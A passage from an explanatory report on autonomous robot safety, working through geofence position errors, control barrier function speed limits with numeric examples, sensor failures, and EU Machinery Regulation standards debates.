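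The measured position is never exact, so the engineer has to add the possible error to the stopping distance. If the cart's position can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the monitor must intervene 0.8 metres before a forbidden ward door instead of 0.7. At half the speed, the cart needs 0.125 metres to brake and covers 0.1 metres while the system responds. With the position error included, the total falls to about 0.33 metres, so the slower cart can use more of its permitted space.

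Outdoors, the position error can be larger than the movement space. If a delivery robot's satellite position is wrong by three metres on a pavement two metres wide, that position can't show whether the robot is on the pavement or in the road. The robot needs another way to locate the kerb, such as a camera. The mine drones have no satellite positioning at all, because the signals don't reach underground.

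A physical stop can replace a geofence in some machines. For example, a steel block can keep an arm from turning past 90 degrees without position measurement or software. The block must still leave room for a person, as the die-casting accident in Michigan showed, and physical stops are impractical for a cart that uses the whole ground floor.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

The monitor described so far either accepts the planner's command or takes over completely. A control barrier function can instead slow the robot by only as much as safety requires.

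Take a cart that is approaching a person who is standing still. Let d be the distance between them and d_min the smallest distance the engineer will accept. The remaining margin is

h = d − d_min

and it must never become negative. If the cart approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks by v metres every second. The engineer requires it to shrink no faster than a fixed multiple, α, of its present size:

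v ≤ α(d − d_min)

Here h is the barrier function. The limit on v falls as the cart gets closer and reaches zero at the minimum distance. With α = 1 per second and d_min = 0.5 metres, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the person | Speed limit | Cart's speed if the planner asks for 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
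| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Even a robot that always drives at the limit will not use up the margin. Its margin after t seconds is

h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt)

which gets ever smaller without reaching zero. A robot fast enough to follow the limit from 2 metres would have a margin of 1.5 metres at the start, 0.55 after one second and 0.2 after two. It would then be 0.7 metres from the person and moving at only 0.2 metres per second.

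This result assumes that the cart can brake at the rate the limit requires, which is αv. With α = 1 and a speed of 1 metre per second, that rate is 1 metre per second squared, the most the cart can manage if it needs half a metre to stop from that speed. With α = 4, the cart could continue at full speed until it was 0.75 metres from the person. It would then need half a metre to brake and would stop 0.25 metres away, half the distance the engineer intended.

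The formula is harder to obey when a person walks towards the cart, because v is the speed at which the two approach each other. At 2 metres the limit is 1.5 metres per second, so if the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the cart would have to back away at 0.1. At 0.8 metres it would have to back away at 1.3 metres per second. While reversing, the cart could hit someone behind it, as the delivery robot did in Tempe.

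The engineer can instead apply the limit to the cart's own speed. The person may then come closer than half a metre, but a cart that responds fast enough will have stopped by then. This is usually acceptable for a cart, but not for a robot holding a knife. The protective distance used for factory arms also includes the robot's reaction time, which the simple formula leaves out.

### Wrong measurements and people inside the boundary

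All these methods depend on accurate measurements. If the cart's scanner overestimates distances by 0.3 metres, the control barrier function stops the cart 0.2 metres from the person instead of 0.5. If the scanner misses the person, the function does not stop the cart for them.

The monitor therefore needs its own reliable sensor, preferably one that fails for different reasons than the planner's, such as the linen cart's bumper. The European Union requires a protective device to stop the moving parts, or prevent them from starting, when one of the device's components fails or is missing. This rule, like the similar one in ISO/TS 15066, covers a broken scanner but not a badly placed one.

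A geofence does not protect people inside the boundary, which is where both the chess robot and the storage cart at Flat Rock harmed people. A designer could reduce that risk by changing the boundary when someone enters, for example by closing part of a corridor to carts while a patient is walking there, but this again requires detecting the person.

Tight limits also make robots slower. With α = 1, the cart needs 2.8 seconds to go from 2 metres to 0.6 metres from a person, twice as long as at a constant 1 metre per second. With α = 0.5, it needs 5.4 seconds. The cart slows to 0.3 metres per second beside waiting patients sitting 0.8 metres away, so it takes 67 seconds instead of 20 to pass a 20-metre row of them.

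A minute's delay hardly matters in a hospital laundry, but it matters more for a robot that works close to people all day, like the one in the kitchen simulations, and its owner may want to switch the protection off. To prevent this, the Regulation requires protective devices that people cannot easily bypass, but people are less likely to try if the limit allows the robot to do useful work.

### What manufacturers and governments disagree about

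Manufacturers still lack official guidance on the clauses that matter most for autonomous robots. The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the four chapters available by November 2026 covered protecting control systems from corruption, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI-based safety functions, and its notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. A manufacturer could therefore have only weeks to find out whether the Commission considers a frozen network "self-evolving".

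Technical standards are also incomplete. A machine that follows a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to comply. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) report that a review of about 670 standards was nearly complete, but participants worried that the standards only partly covered the new requirements on AI and on security against tampering. For humanoids, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a trade magazine article, reports that the law is developing faster than the standards for balancing robots.

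Many of the position papers sent to the Commission called for a delay to the security provisions until they matched another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission replied in April 2026 that it foresaw no delay, and a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" anyway. The minutes record no objection to the duty on task and movement space. That may mean manufacturers accept the duty, or that few expect their machines to count as self-evolving.

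Participants at the meeting also disagreed about physical guards. France argued that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, conflicted with the Regulation because it would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards were impractical. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only acceptable option. A rule that always required a guard would work well for protecting a mechanic at a welding cell, but it would be unworkable for a robot that hands parts to a person. The participants agreed that the draft needed improvement.

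They also discussed a study the Commission had ordered on machine accidents. Some wanted investigators to establish in each case whether the machine was at fault, and member states agreed. This would be useful only if "fault" includes functional insufficiencies such as the one at Flat Rock.

The study relies mainly on workplace accidents, because the Commission could not combine its figures with those in the European Injury Database, which also covers accidents elsewhere. A child hurt by a robot at a chess tournament or a dance show would probably not appear in the study, although the Commission may use such accident data when it considers which machines need an outside assessment.
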